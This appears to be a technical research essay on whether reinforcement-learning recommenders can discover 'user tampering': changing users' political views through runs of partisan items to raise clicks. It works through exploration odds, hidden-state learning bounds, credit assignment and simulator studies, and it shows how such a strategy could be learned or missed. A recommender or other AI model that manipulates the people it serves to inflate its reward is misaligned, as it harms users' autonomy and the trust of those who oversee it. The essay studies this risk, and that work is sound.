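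Training would lower these odds further. Every run of fewer than seven right-wing items loses clicks, so a policy-gradient learner becomes less likely to show these items each time it learns from such a run. If their share falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a run of seven falls from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²¹.

The calculation assumes that the recommender draws each exploratory item independently, as the common methods do. A recommender could also explore by session. If it picked one of the three sources at random in 1% of sessions and kept to it throughout, one session in 300 would contain only right-wing items. Whether the recommender is likely to try a threshold strategy therefore depends on how long it keeps to an unusual choice, as well as how often it makes one.

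Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a general measure of how well placed a base policy is to find a strategy. They study language models, where the base policy is the pre-trained model. Their *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability of producing a response to the base policy's. It is roughly how many responses one must draw from the base policy before a very good one appears by chance. They proved that any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of this many samples, unless a strong penalty keeps the learner close to the base policy. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of responses someone has to score, but not the number the model has to generate.

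If a whole session with the partisan user counts as one response, a random policy produces the best session with probability 1 in 2.1 × 10¹⁴. A policy that shows left-wing items 98% of the time and each of the other sources 1% of the time does hardly better, at 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. It is much more likely to get the 23 left-wing items right, but it loses nearly all of that advantage on the seven right-wing ones. Competence therefore helps a learner find tampering only if it can discover the strategy piece by piece. Similarly, Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about how values depend on the features of a response, a learner that explores step by step needs good coverage only of single steps. For the 98% policy, that means a coverage ratio of about 100 instead of 10¹⁴.

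### Whether better exploration would find it

Researchers have long sought more systematic alternatives to random exploration, usually by adding a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Such a bonus could in principle lead a recommender to try seven right-wing items in a row simply because it had never done so. In practice, the results are mixed. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) calls efficient exploration "a major unsolved problem" and notes that even the strongest bonus methods struggle with the hardest games. *POPE* (2026) likewise found that standard exploration methods made few hard problems solvable for a small language model.

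Mhammedi and Cohan's own method does much better on such games. A group of simulated players act at random for a few steps at a time. The algorithm then moves any players that have failed to the most successful player's position, breaking ties in favor of the least familiar position. The method needed about a tenth as many interactions as the standard bonus methods. Policies trained on the resulting gameplay achieved record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture for methods without game-specific knowledge.

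The method depends on resetting the game to an earlier state, but a recommender cannot restore a person's earlier opinions and try a different article. A company could reset simulated users, but the search would find the threshold only if the simulation contained it. Even then, this search would probably miss the strategy, because it favours whichever player has collected the most reward so far. After seven recommendations, a session of right-wing items has 0.7 expected clicks and a session of left-wing items has 2.8, so the algorithm would usually abandon the right-wing session just before the tampering began to increase clicks.

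A learner can also produce a good session and fail to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the best experience that PPO and deep Q-networks generated during training with the performance of the policies they learned. Across a range of environments, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policies' performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned policy scored close to zero even though the learner had produced many high-scoring games. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar states improved the scores but widened the gap, so the learners made poorer use of the better experience.

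This problem would be harder for a recommender, because users click partly by chance. The luckiest 5% of honest sessions with the partisan user average about 17.5 clicks, almost the same as the average tampering session. (Berseth guarded against such luck by repeating part of the analysis in fully deterministic games.) The learner would therefore learn very little from one session that contains the strategy. With a threshold at seven, it would need several such sessions before the gain of six clicks stood out, so it would need several times as many sessions in total as the odds of a single run suggest.

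### Turner's argument about rewards that never arrive

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues generally that we should not expect a learner to find whatever would earn the most reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which Turner contrasts with value iteration. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would pass its value back, state by state, until the best policy was to travel there and take it. Under policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it, and a real agent never tries the drug, so the drug's reward has no effect on what the agent learns. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the convergence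 theorems do not apply to real agents "even a little".

Turner mainly argues against the idea that trained agents will come to value reward for its own sake, for example by seizing the button that delivers it. User tampering does not require this, because a recommender that opens with right-wing items gets its extra clicks by making recommendations as usual and need not represent reward at all. Turner's premise about exploration, that training does not move an agent towards rewards it has never encountered, still applies to user tampering.

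For gradual influence, the premise is true but does not protect the user, because the recommender can learn the strategy without first trying all of it. A single stray right-wing item brings in a little extra reward, so training makes such items more common in the opening. Some sessions then contain two, which earn still more reward, and the learner can eventually reach seven without ever jumping there from none. In Turner's example, the equivalent would be a drug whose first grain was within reach and which rewarded each step towards the rest.

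The argument holds with a threshold at seven, because a policy-gradient learner that explores one item at a time will almost never receive the reward for a complete run, and the rewards it does receive all discourage showing right-wing items. Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever correlates with reward in training. In these sessions, clicks correlate with left-wing items, so "show left-leaning users left-wing items" fits the learner's experience as well as "do whatever gets the most clicks".

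The comparison with drugs is misleading in one respect, because an ordinary recommender does not predict what an exploratory item will do to a user. Turner's agent avoids drugs because trying them would be stupid, and a person may well know this in advance. Engineers decide how much the recommender explores, and it loses only 0.3 clicks by showing a right-wing item. If it fails to find a threshold strategy, that is because the required run of items is improbable, not because it avoids trying them. Engineers can unintentionally remove that obstacle by increasing exploration or making it more persistent.

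Whether a learner has to try the strategy before adopting it also depends on the type of algorithm. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for learners outside the policy-gradient setting, particularly those that build a model of their environment and plan with it, because a planner can choose a sequence it has never tried. A model of the partisan user, fitted to sessions with one or two right-wing items, would show the click probability rising from 0.4 to 0.44 and then to 0.48. A planner could extend the pattern and go directly to a run of seven. If the influence instead has a threshold at seven items, data from runs of up to six would show no change. The planner would have no reason to try a seventh item unless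 it had learned about the threshold elsewhere, as a language model might have from texts about persuasion.

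## Hidden user state: whether the learner can tell what it changed

When a recommender shows a left-leaning reader a right-wing item, it can learn the item's effect only from later clicks, and people in quite different states can produce the same clicks. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, the students Alice and Bob have identical records, so any rule that uses only those records must treat them alike, even though Alice clicked for the politics and Bob for the photos of his friends.

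A decision process with a hidden state is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The standard way to act in one is to track a *belief state*, which *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines as the probability distribution over the hidden state given the whole history of observations and actions. Suppose half the students with this record resemble Alice and click on a federal politics article with probability 0.5, while the other half resemble Bob and click with probability 0.1. The recommender's belief that a student resembles Alice starts at 50%, then rises to 83% if the student clicks or falls to 36% if not. If articles also change their readers, the recommender must adjust the belief again for the article's effect.

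Planning with beliefs about a user's type can look like tampering. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models users who have fixed types and leave at the first item they dislike. In its example, two types are equally common. The first type likes category A with probability 0.95, and the second likes it with probability 0.1. Both types tend to like category B, with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81. A newcomer is more likely to like B than A (80% against 52.5%), but always showing B earns an average of 4.01 likes per user, while always showing A earns 9.55, because users of the first type stay for an average of 19 likes. The better policy accepts a lower chance of an immediate like, but it doesn't change anyone's tastes.

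### Why a record of clicks can be enough

Computing a belief state requires a model of how users behave and change. Sinha and Mahajan therefore consider learners that keep some other summary of the history and update it after every step. A learner can choose actions as well from this summary as from the full history if the summary, together with the next action, predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would.

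For a partisan user with a known leaning and a fixed polarisation factor p, the learner can track the user's state by counting n, the number of right-wing items shown so far. The probability of a click on a left-wing item is min(0.75, 0.4pⁿ). Because the session has a fixed length, the learner also needs to know how many recommendations remain. A table indexed by these two numbers can hold the best tampering strategy without representing the user's beliefs. A learner can therefore exploit a change in someone's mind using only features of the history that predict later reward.

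The six counts in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation fall slightly short of this standard because the recommender must also infer which of five kinds of user it is serving, and the counts omit the order of events. Three clicks on left-wing items suggest different things about a user depending on whether they came before or after a run of right-wing items. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose Q-learning for its convergence guarantee, but strictly speaking that guarantee does not cover their simulation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that Q-learning handles small violations of this kind well, although it can oscillate in some simple environments. In the simulation, Q-learning still learned to tamper.

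### What theory says about learning with a hidden state

In the worst case, a hidden state makes the number of sessions needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of steps per session. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that for any algorithm there is a problem with K actions, H steps and only 2H hidden states that takes on the order of Kᴴ sessions to solve reliably. The bound holds even if the learner searches only among policies that use just the current observation, and even if it is given a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one.

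Learning becomes tractable in their setting when the correct value function is among the candidates and depends only on the current observation and action. This is close to the case where counts are enough, if we treat the recommender's whole record as the current observation. But their guarantee also requires deterministic transitions, and transitions are not deterministic when users click partly by chance.

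Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, start from what makes the hard problems hard. These problems are combination locks in which a wrong action goes unnoticed, because the good and bad states look identical until the end. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call *weakly revealing*. Let each column of a matrix O give the probabilities of the possible observations in one hidden state. With S hidden states, the condition is

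σ_S(O) ≥ α > 0

where σ_S is the S-th largest singular value. It ensures that no two mixtures of different states produce the same observations. If a single observation is not enough, the condition can apply to sequences of m observations instead. The number of sessions needed is then polynomial in the numbers of states, observations and steps, in 1/α and in Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions. Liu and colleagues also proved that some dependence on 1/α and exponential growth in m are unavoidable.

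For a reader in one of two states, α is between 71% and 100% of the difference in click probability between the states. This is because, if the reader clicks on the item shown with probability a in one state and b in the other, the determinant of O is a − b and its larger singular value lies between 1 and √2. α is about 0.35 when the two click probabilities are 0.40 and 0.75, 0.04 when they are 0.40 and 0.44, and 0.0004 when they are 0.40 and 0.4004.

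These results bound how much data a learner needs, but not how much computation. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, then follows the most optimistic of them, which is infeasible for large problems. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, somewhat worse than polynomial, under a similar condition. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that access to the hidden state during training reduces the data requirement to polynomial, and that it is unknown whether a learner can match this without such access. A company could give a recommender that access when training it on simulated users, but not on real people.

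A recommender that learns from the logs of an older one faces a further obstacle. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with two artificial processes, each containing a hidden bit, that differ only in how the bit is first set. The old policy preserves the bit with probability 1/4 at each step and otherwise resets it. The new policy, whose value the learner wants to estimate, always preserves the bit and is worth 1/4 in one process and 3/4 in the other. Observations reveal the current bit well enough to satisfy a condition like Liu's, but a reset erases all evidence of which process produced the log. With 30 steps, any method needs at least about 5 × 10¹⁶ logged sessions to distinguish the two processes reliably.

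The equivalent for a recommender would be an older system that usually followed partisan items with content that undid their effect. Its logs could show clearly how partisan each reader was at any moment, but contain almost no evidence of how an uninterrupted run of partisan items would affect readers. This problem does not arise with the partisan user, because nothing in the session reverses the influence.

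### Whether users reveal their state soon enough

Recommenders plausibly meet the weakly revealing condition for changes in the user that affect reward. Because reward comes from clicks, a change can increase reward only if it eventually affects clicks, so the learner gains nothing by producing or detecting changes that never do.

A change in the user's preferences may show up only on certain items, however. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a rating is uᵀx plus noise, where u represents the item and x the user's current preferences, so what the learner can infer about x depends on the item. The partisan user clicks on centrist items with probability 0.1 however partisan they have become, so only left-wing items reveal the change. These are also the items the learner has most reason to show. A platform could also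 measure the hidden state directly, for instance with an accurate survey of users' opinions. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proves that such measurements guarantee a strong form of the revealing condition when rewards depend only on what the learner can observe.

When influence is gradual, a reader's state affects the next click on a left-wing item, so m is small and the difficulty comes from α. With a threshold of seven items, clicks reveal no change until the run is complete, so m is about seven and Aᵐ is again 2,187. The recommender already has a record of the items it showed, so a better memory would not help. It has no evidence that the number of items matters.

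### Delay and noise

Even when clicks reveal the change, the learner must connect it with the item that caused it, perhaps many steps earlier. This is called *credit assignment*. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures the length of credit assignment as the number of steps before the better action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives. If the partisan user sees one right-wing item followed by left-wing items only, the length is 9 steps at p = 1.1, because the right-wing item loses 0.3 clicks and each later item recovers 0.04. At p = 1.03 it is 27 steps, nearly the whole session.

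Chance makes the connection harder to detect. Suppose a learner compares two groups of users, or *arms*, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of observations it needs in each arm is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of one observation. For a click with probability 0.4, σ² is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 therefore takes about 2,400 observations per arm, and detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.4004 takes about 23.5 million. An effect one hundredth as large needs ten thousand times as much data.

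How long the effect lasts, and what the learner compares, can matter as much as its size:

| Effect of one right-wing item on later left-wing items | What the learner compares | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.44, on the next item only | Clicks on that item | 2,400 |
| 0.40 to 0.44, on all 29 later items | Total later clicks | 80 |
| 0.40 to 0.44, on the last item only | Total later clicks | 68,000 |
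| 0.40 to 0.4004, on the next item only | Clicks on that item | 23.5 million |
| 0.40 to 0.4004, on all 29 later items | Total later clicks | 810,000 |

A lasting effect is easier to detect over a longer period, because the extra clicks accumulate faster than the noise. Including the loss on the right-wing item raises the 80 sessions in the table to about 155, which is still few. A brief effect late in the session is much harder to detect for a learner such as REINFORCE, which credits an action with everything that follows, because the clicks on 28 unaffected items add only noise. Some methods try to remove this noise. *TRACE* (2026) describes one of them, RUDDER, which moves a delayed reward back to the decisions that made it predictable.

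Q-learning avoids some of the noise by passing value back one step at a time, but it can only do this using what is in the learner's record. If the record covers just the last ten items, a right-wing item from step three is no longer in it by step twenty. The learner then can't link that item to the extra clicks unless something still in the record, such as a recent run of clicks, serves as a proxy for it.

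Differences between readers can add far more noise than the randomness of individual clicks. A rise in click probability from 0.40 to 0.4004 makes up for the 0.3 clicks lost only if it lasts for more than 750 recommendations. If it lasts for 1,500, the net gain is 0.3 clicks. The learner would need about 63,000 readers per arm to detect that gain if every reader started at exactly 0.40. If readers' starting probabilities instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would need about 4 million per arm, because it cannot easily distinguish a reader it has influenced from one who was already more likely to click.

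### An average effect and a personal strategy

A platform with hundreds of millions of users could put 23.5 million in each arm of an experiment, so it could detect a very small average effect. But it would not learn from this which item to show to which user.

Suppose half the readers on a news app are left-leaning partisan users and half are their right-leaning mirror images. On average, right-wing items raise later clicks on left-wing items, because they polarise the left-leaning half. If the recommender exploited this at p = 1.1 by showing everyone seven right-wing items and then 23 left-wing ones, it would get 17.95 clicks from each left-leaning reader but only 5.1 from each right-leaning reader. The average of about 11.5 is below the 12 clicks it would get by showing each reader items from their own side. In this example, tampering increases clicks only if the recommender adapts it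 to each reader's leaning.

A strategy that depends on who the user is takes much more data to discover than one that works on nearly everyone, such as showing more of some habit-forming format. With 1,000 groups of readers and 1,000 kinds of item, there are a million pairs to test. If the learner treats every pair separately, it needs about 2.4 billion observations of the items under test to detect effects of 0.04, and about 23.5 trillion to detect effects of 0.0004. Even if no item had any effect, about 25,000 pairs would seem to increase clicks by chance at the 5% significance level.

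### What longer histories change

A recommender can feed a user's whole history to a *sequence model*, a neural network that processes events in order, which the six counts omit. The model may also be able to distinguish Alice from Bob, if Bob's older clicks show that he opens anything with his friends in it.

A long history also lets the learner compare users with their own past. In the example that needed 4 million readers per arm, suppose the learner has 1,500 earlier recommendations for each reader and subtracts the reader's earlier click rate from the later one. If the click rate would otherwise have stayed the same, the learner needs only about 125,000 readers per arm.

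Ni and colleagues tested memory and credit assignment separately and found that an agent can remember an event and still fail at credit assignment. In their first task, an agent saw a sign at the start of a corridor and had to remember it to choose the correct turn at the end. Agents with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, succeeded when the corridor took 1,500 steps, but agents with an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, began to fail at 250. In the second task, the agent first had to step away from the corridor to read the sign, and this move was rewarded only at the end. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps, although transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100.

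The second task is closer to tampering, since the first move helps only later. The networks were small and trained for at most 10 million steps, so the exact limits are weak evidence about larger systems. Still, the partisan user's delays of 9 to 27 steps are well within the range where these agents learned, whereas an effect that takes hundreds of recommendations to make up for the reward lost in producing it is not.

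More history can also make learning harder. In a simulated robot task with a million training steps, *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) found that an agent that learned which four observations to keep did better than one that received the full history. A learner may therefore find a tampering strategy sooner from a short record that happens to contain the right features, as the six counts nearly do, than from a complete record.

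A sequence model can also learn explicitly how recommendations change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained one on records of the items that simulated users saw and the items they chose. The network estimated each user's next preferences, and the user's choice was then predicted from these with an assumed rule for how people choose. Training needed only the actual choices, because better preference estimates predicted them better. The model predicted how users would change under a new recommender almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

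Carroll and colleagues built the model to detect and penalise unwanted changes, but a recommender could use the same predictions to plan them. The predictions are most reliable when the logs come from many different recommenders. If no earlier system showed left-leaning readers a run of right-wing items, the model has to extrapolate the effect of such a run from cases the network treats as similar.

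## Function approximation: when neural networks help or hinder discovery

A table cannot extrapolate in this way, because correcting one entry leaves all the others unchanged. In exchange, it comes with Q-learning's convergence guarantee. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the values of the best policy, with probability 1, if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on used for each entry satisfy

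Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

The first sum lets the learner overcome any initial error, and the second makes the noise average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. A constant step size satisfies only the first, so the entries keep fluctuating. Watkins and Dayan also point out that the recorded steps don't have to form continuous sessions, so Q-learning can assemble a strategy from pieces of different sessions even if no session contains all of it.

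In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the six counts record how many recommendations from each of three sources the user clicked or didn't click. With up to 30 recommendations, there are 1,947,792 possible combinations of these counts. Just before the thirtieth recommendation, 278,256 combinations are possible and each session reaches only one of them, so trying all three sources once in each takes at least 834,768 sessions. That is feasible in a simulation, but the total number of combinations rises to about 1.1 trillion with 300 recommendations and three sources, and to about 47 trillion with 30 recommendations and ten sources.

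The theorem also does not specify how long convergence takes. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) proves that the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the discount factor as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, an improvement on earlier bounds, in which the exponent was at least five. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000. The long horizon that makes tampering worthwhile therefore also makes the values take more samples to learn.

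A large platform therefore needs a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not use one because Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with anything other than a look-up table.

### How a network can miss the strategy

Afsar and colleagues warn about instability, which can arise when a learner combines function approximation, estimates built on other estimates, and data from another policy. This combination is known as the *deadly triad*. According to the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of these are safe together, but all three can make the learner's weights grow without bound.

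Even a network with a single weight w can produce estimates that keep growing. Suppose it values a reader's record at w × n, where n is the number of right-wing items shown so far, and its log contains only steps at which n went from 1 to 2 without a click. Each update moves the estimate for n = 1, which is w, towards 0.999 × 2w. Raising w also raises this target, so the estimate never reaches it. With α = 0.1, w grows by about 10% per update, and 100 updates raise an estimate of one click to about 13,500, even though a session has only 30 recommendations. If the log also followed these readers to the end of their sessions, their actual clicks would pull w back down.

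Such an error does not reliably prevent tampering. This network overrates right-wing items, so it would show them even to readers they do not influence. Divergence is also not inevitable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and Strub, 2018) notes that several algorithms combine all three elements successfully.

Smaller errors can still prevent an algorithm from finding a strategy if they accumulate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared deep Q-networks that update from the next step with others that update from several steps ahead. Errors built up along the chain of one-step updates, and larger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. For the partisan user at p = 1.1, a right-wing opening followed by left-wing items gains 0.86 clicks. If the network undervalues the sessions that follow this opening by 0.03 clicks per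 step, the errors add up to 0.87 clicks over 29 steps, which cancels the gain in the network's estimate.

Updating from several steps ahead shortens the chain of updates, but the estimate then depends on what the logged policy did in those steps. If that policy showed readers random items after a right-wing opening, the opening seems to gain only 0.04 clicks. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off and offers a method that balances the two kinds of update automatically. The method avoided both failures on a combination-lock task and outperformed earlier methods on long-horizon benchmarks, so this obstacle is becoming less serious.

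A network can also miss the strategy because its inputs leave out the change in the user. Suppose a Q-network receives only the reader's leaning and the number of recommendations left. Right-wing and left-wing items then lead to the same next input, and so to the same estimate of future clicks. The left-wing item always looks better by at least 0.3 clicks, and no amount of data will change this. With the same inputs, REINFORCE could still learn to tamper. It credits the early recommendations with all the clicks that follow, and the rule "right-wing for seven steps, then left-wing" requires only the step number.

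Policy-gradient learners have a different weakness, which is that the gradient vanishes for rare actions. Suppose the policy opens with a right-wing item with probability ε, otherwise shows only left-wing items, and sets ε by passing a single weight through a logistic function. The derivative of expected clicks with respect to that weight is

ε(1 − ε) × 0.86

The gradient shrinks with ε, and the number of updates needed to make the opening common is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the base policy opens with a right-wing item once in 10,000 sessions, learning takes about 100 times as many updates as it would if the policy did so once in 100.

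With a threshold at seven items, the gradient points the wrong way. Suppose the policy shows a right-wing item with probability ε in each of the first seven positions and left-wing items otherwise. Each right-wing item loses 0.3 clicks, and a complete run adds 0.35 clicks at each of the 23 later steps, so the expected total is

12 − 2.1ε + 8.05ε⁷

Total clicks fall as ε, the share of opening items that are right-wing, rises from 0, and they start to increase only when ε passes about 0.58. Serving the reader's present tastes is therefore a local optimum. A learner that follows the gradient returns to it unless ε is already above that threshold, even though tampering every time would yield 17.95 clicks.

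Logged data can also keep a learner close to an older recommender's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the older policy showed the least valuable items most often. Without a correction, the new policy learned to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log, so it would pick the best item only 4.5% of the time. Reweighting the logged choices recovered the best item, but this works only if the older policy sometimes showed it.

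Finally, a learner's settings can give later rewards too little weight for it to discover tampering that pays off slowly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained PPO and a version of the deep Q-network to adjust the settings of another algorithm. Both did well on small problems and failed on larger ones, which took more steps. The paper attributes this to the standard discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective planning horizon of 100 steps. With that discount factor, a click 750 recommendations away is worth 0.05% of a click now. A recommender would therefore ignore an influence as weak as the rise from 0.40 to 0.4004, which takes 750 recommendations to make up for the clicks lost in producing it.

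### What a network gains by pooling users

A neural network needs far less data than a tabular learner if it treats similar users alike. With 1,000 groups of readers and 1,000 kinds of item, testing every pair separately for an effect of 0.04 takes about 2.4 billion observations. Suppose the network already represents each reader's and each item's leaning, and the effect depends only on whether the two are opposed. Every opposed pair then provides evidence about the same effect, so about 2,400 observations per arm are enough. The network is likely to have learned these features already, because they predict clicks. Training a network on users' current tastes can therefore give it much of what it needs to discover how to change them.

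Pooling data across readers helps only if the network still distinguishes readers who respond differently. If it treated left-leaning readers and their right-leaning counterparts alike, it would drop the tampering strategy, because the strategy loses clicks on average across the two groups.

A learned strategy can also carry over to users who were absent from training. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their recommender on four new kinds of simulated user and found that it followed the same tampering strategy with them. Their learner used a table instead of a neural network. The table was indexed by click counts rather than by user, so it pooled evidence from all users with the same counts. A neural network also pools evidence from users with similar counts.

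### Why random exploration can be enough

Pooling also makes random exploration more effective. GORP, the simple algorithm behind the effective horizon, estimates an action's value by returning to the same state many times and averaging the results. It fails when transitions are random, because the learner may never see the same state twice. In a sequel to that work, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced the averages with predictions from a neural network. Their algorithm, called SQIRL, learns the policy for each step i in turn:

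1. Play m sessions, following the policy learned so far until step i and choosing at random from then on.
2. Train the network to predict the remaining reward from the state and action at step i + k − 1. This estimates the values of the random policy.
3. Work back to step i in k − 1 rounds. In each round, train the network to predict the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value at the next step.
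4. From then on, take the action with the highest estimate at step i, and move on to the next step.

If k is 1, there is no third stage, and SQIRL simply acts greedily on the random policy's values. The *stochastic effective horizon* measures how hard a problem is for this kind of learner:

H̄ = the minimum over k of k + log_A(1/Δₖ²)

A is the number of actions, as before. Δₖ is the smallest gap, across all states, between the estimated values of the best action and the next best. Rewards are scaled so that a session's total lies between 0 and 1. The minimum covers only those k for which acting greedily is optimal when the estimates are exact.

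If values are a linear function of d features, SQIRL needs on the order of kT³ × d × A^H̄ / ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the length of the session and ε is now the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. With a table, the number of states times the number of actions replaces d. In the political simulation, that product is several million, and a network could replace it with the number of features that matter. The bound for neural networks has an extra factor of 5ᵏ, which is small when a short lookahead is enough.

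Laidlaw and colleagues tested SQIRL on versions of their 155 benchmark environments in which each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 environments, a deep Q-network 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and the deep Q-network solved, and none that both failed to solve. The correlation between the number of steps SQIRL needed and the number PPO needed was 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO and the deep Q-network.

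Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that deep learners often succeed with random exploration because a few steps of lookahead from random play are often enough to find good actions, and because networks predict well on data similar to their training data. They tuned SQIRL's k and m separately for each environment, so the algorithm is better suited to explaining deep learners than to replacing them.

Both conditions matter for tampering. With k = 1, SQIRL would learn to show the partisan user a single right-wing item, as GORP does from random play, and would miss most of the gain. The second condition is harder for a real recommender to meet. A competent base policy rarely produces runs of right-wing items, so the network's predictions about them are extrapolations, which the theorem does not cover.

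### Deep learners against myopic ones in simulators

Recommendation simulators test more directly whether deep learners can exploit changes in users. The possible gain depends on the simulated users. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) proves that for any factor, however large, there are users for whom the best policy earns at least that many times as much as the myopic policy.

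*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which recommendations can affect users in two ways. Users who have recently clicked on too many items about the same topic get bored and stop clicking for five steps, and each click moves the user's tastes slightly towards the item. The myopic benchmark, the Greedy Oracle, always shows the items that best match the user's true current tastes. The main comparison is with soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates values. The table gives the average number of clicks per session when SAC could observe the user's true state.

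| Task | Greedy Oracle | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Single items, users unaffected by recommendations | 100 | about 100 |
| Single items, with boredom and influence | about 50 | about 70 |
| Ranking ten items, users unaffected | 21.45 | 19.01 |
| Ranking ten items, with boredom | 13.69 | 14.82 |

SAC beat the myopic benchmark only when recommendations affected users. It did so even with users it was not trained on, and in the single-item task it took only 50,000 steps. REINFORCE stayed below the Greedy Oracle in the same task, but it was at a disadvantage because it did not use the simulator's own descriptions of the items.

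SAC's advantage depended on those descriptions. In a task with boredom and lists of ten items, SAC beat the Greedy Oracle by a wide margin when given the exact topic features that determined the simulated clicks. The advantage disappeared when the features were estimated from logged clicks, as they would have to be on a real platform. SAC also failed to beat the Greedy Oracle when the user's state was hidden and clicks followed tastes closely. That comparison favored the Greedy Oracle, which still saw the true state, as no real click predictor can.

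SAC's gain came largely from avoiding user boredom. This arguably counts as exploitation under Kasirzadeh and Evans's Definition 2, since the learner would choose different items if recommendations had no effect on users. But it is much easier to discover than a polarising strategy, because in this simulator a slightly less relevant item usually still gets a click and variety helps within a few steps. Deffayet and colleagues also set the discount factor at 0.8 in these tasks. With that discounting, showing the partisan user a right-wing item is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 1.19, compared with 1.026 without discounting.

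More recent comparisons also find that a long-horizon objective does not guarantee long-horizon behaviour. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) tested two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and DDPG. Both earned reasonable rewards in each round, but their sessions were much shorter and their total rewards much lower than those of the paper's own method, which adds a language model. Both had apparently learned to serve users' current tastes, missing the larger reward from keeping users interested.

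Learners that build a model of the user tend to do better. In *DARLR* (2025), they generally beat bandits and model-free deep learners on KuaiRand and KuaiRec, two datasets where pursuing the highest immediate reward often ended sessions early. Model-free learners were competitive on two other datasets, where all methods reached the maximum session length.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 730-day simulation of patients whose willingness to follow a programme depended on their earlier treatment. A myopic bandit did well at low discount factors. At higher ones, a learner that planned with a model outperformed both the bandit and the Q-learners, because the amount of data Q-learning needs grows faster with the horizon.

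The relevance of such results to tampering depends on how the simulated users can change. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) examined KuaiSim, a simulator whose users leave when their patience runs out. Users lose more patience when they respond positively to none of the items in a set than when they respond positively to at least one, so the learner can benefit from planning ahead. But the paper found that clicks varied little between users, so the learner would gain little by tailoring its strategy to each user's tastes.

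Researchers can also compare recommenders on logs from real users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) found that a REINFORCE recommender had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained only to predict users' choices, though it was slightly worse at predicting them. The reward estimates rely on a model of user feedback, so they can include influence on users only as far as that model does.

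A learned simulator can represent such effects explicitly. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one that revises a user's predicted interest when the user's history changes. Over ten turns, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning collected more simulated reward than one trained by imitation. If such a simulator captured a real way to polarise users, a recommender could learn the strategy without trying it on anyone. If the simulator instead overestimated the effect of some items, the recommender would learn to exploit the error by showing those items, and real users would not respond as predicted.

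## Simulated recommenders that learned to tamper

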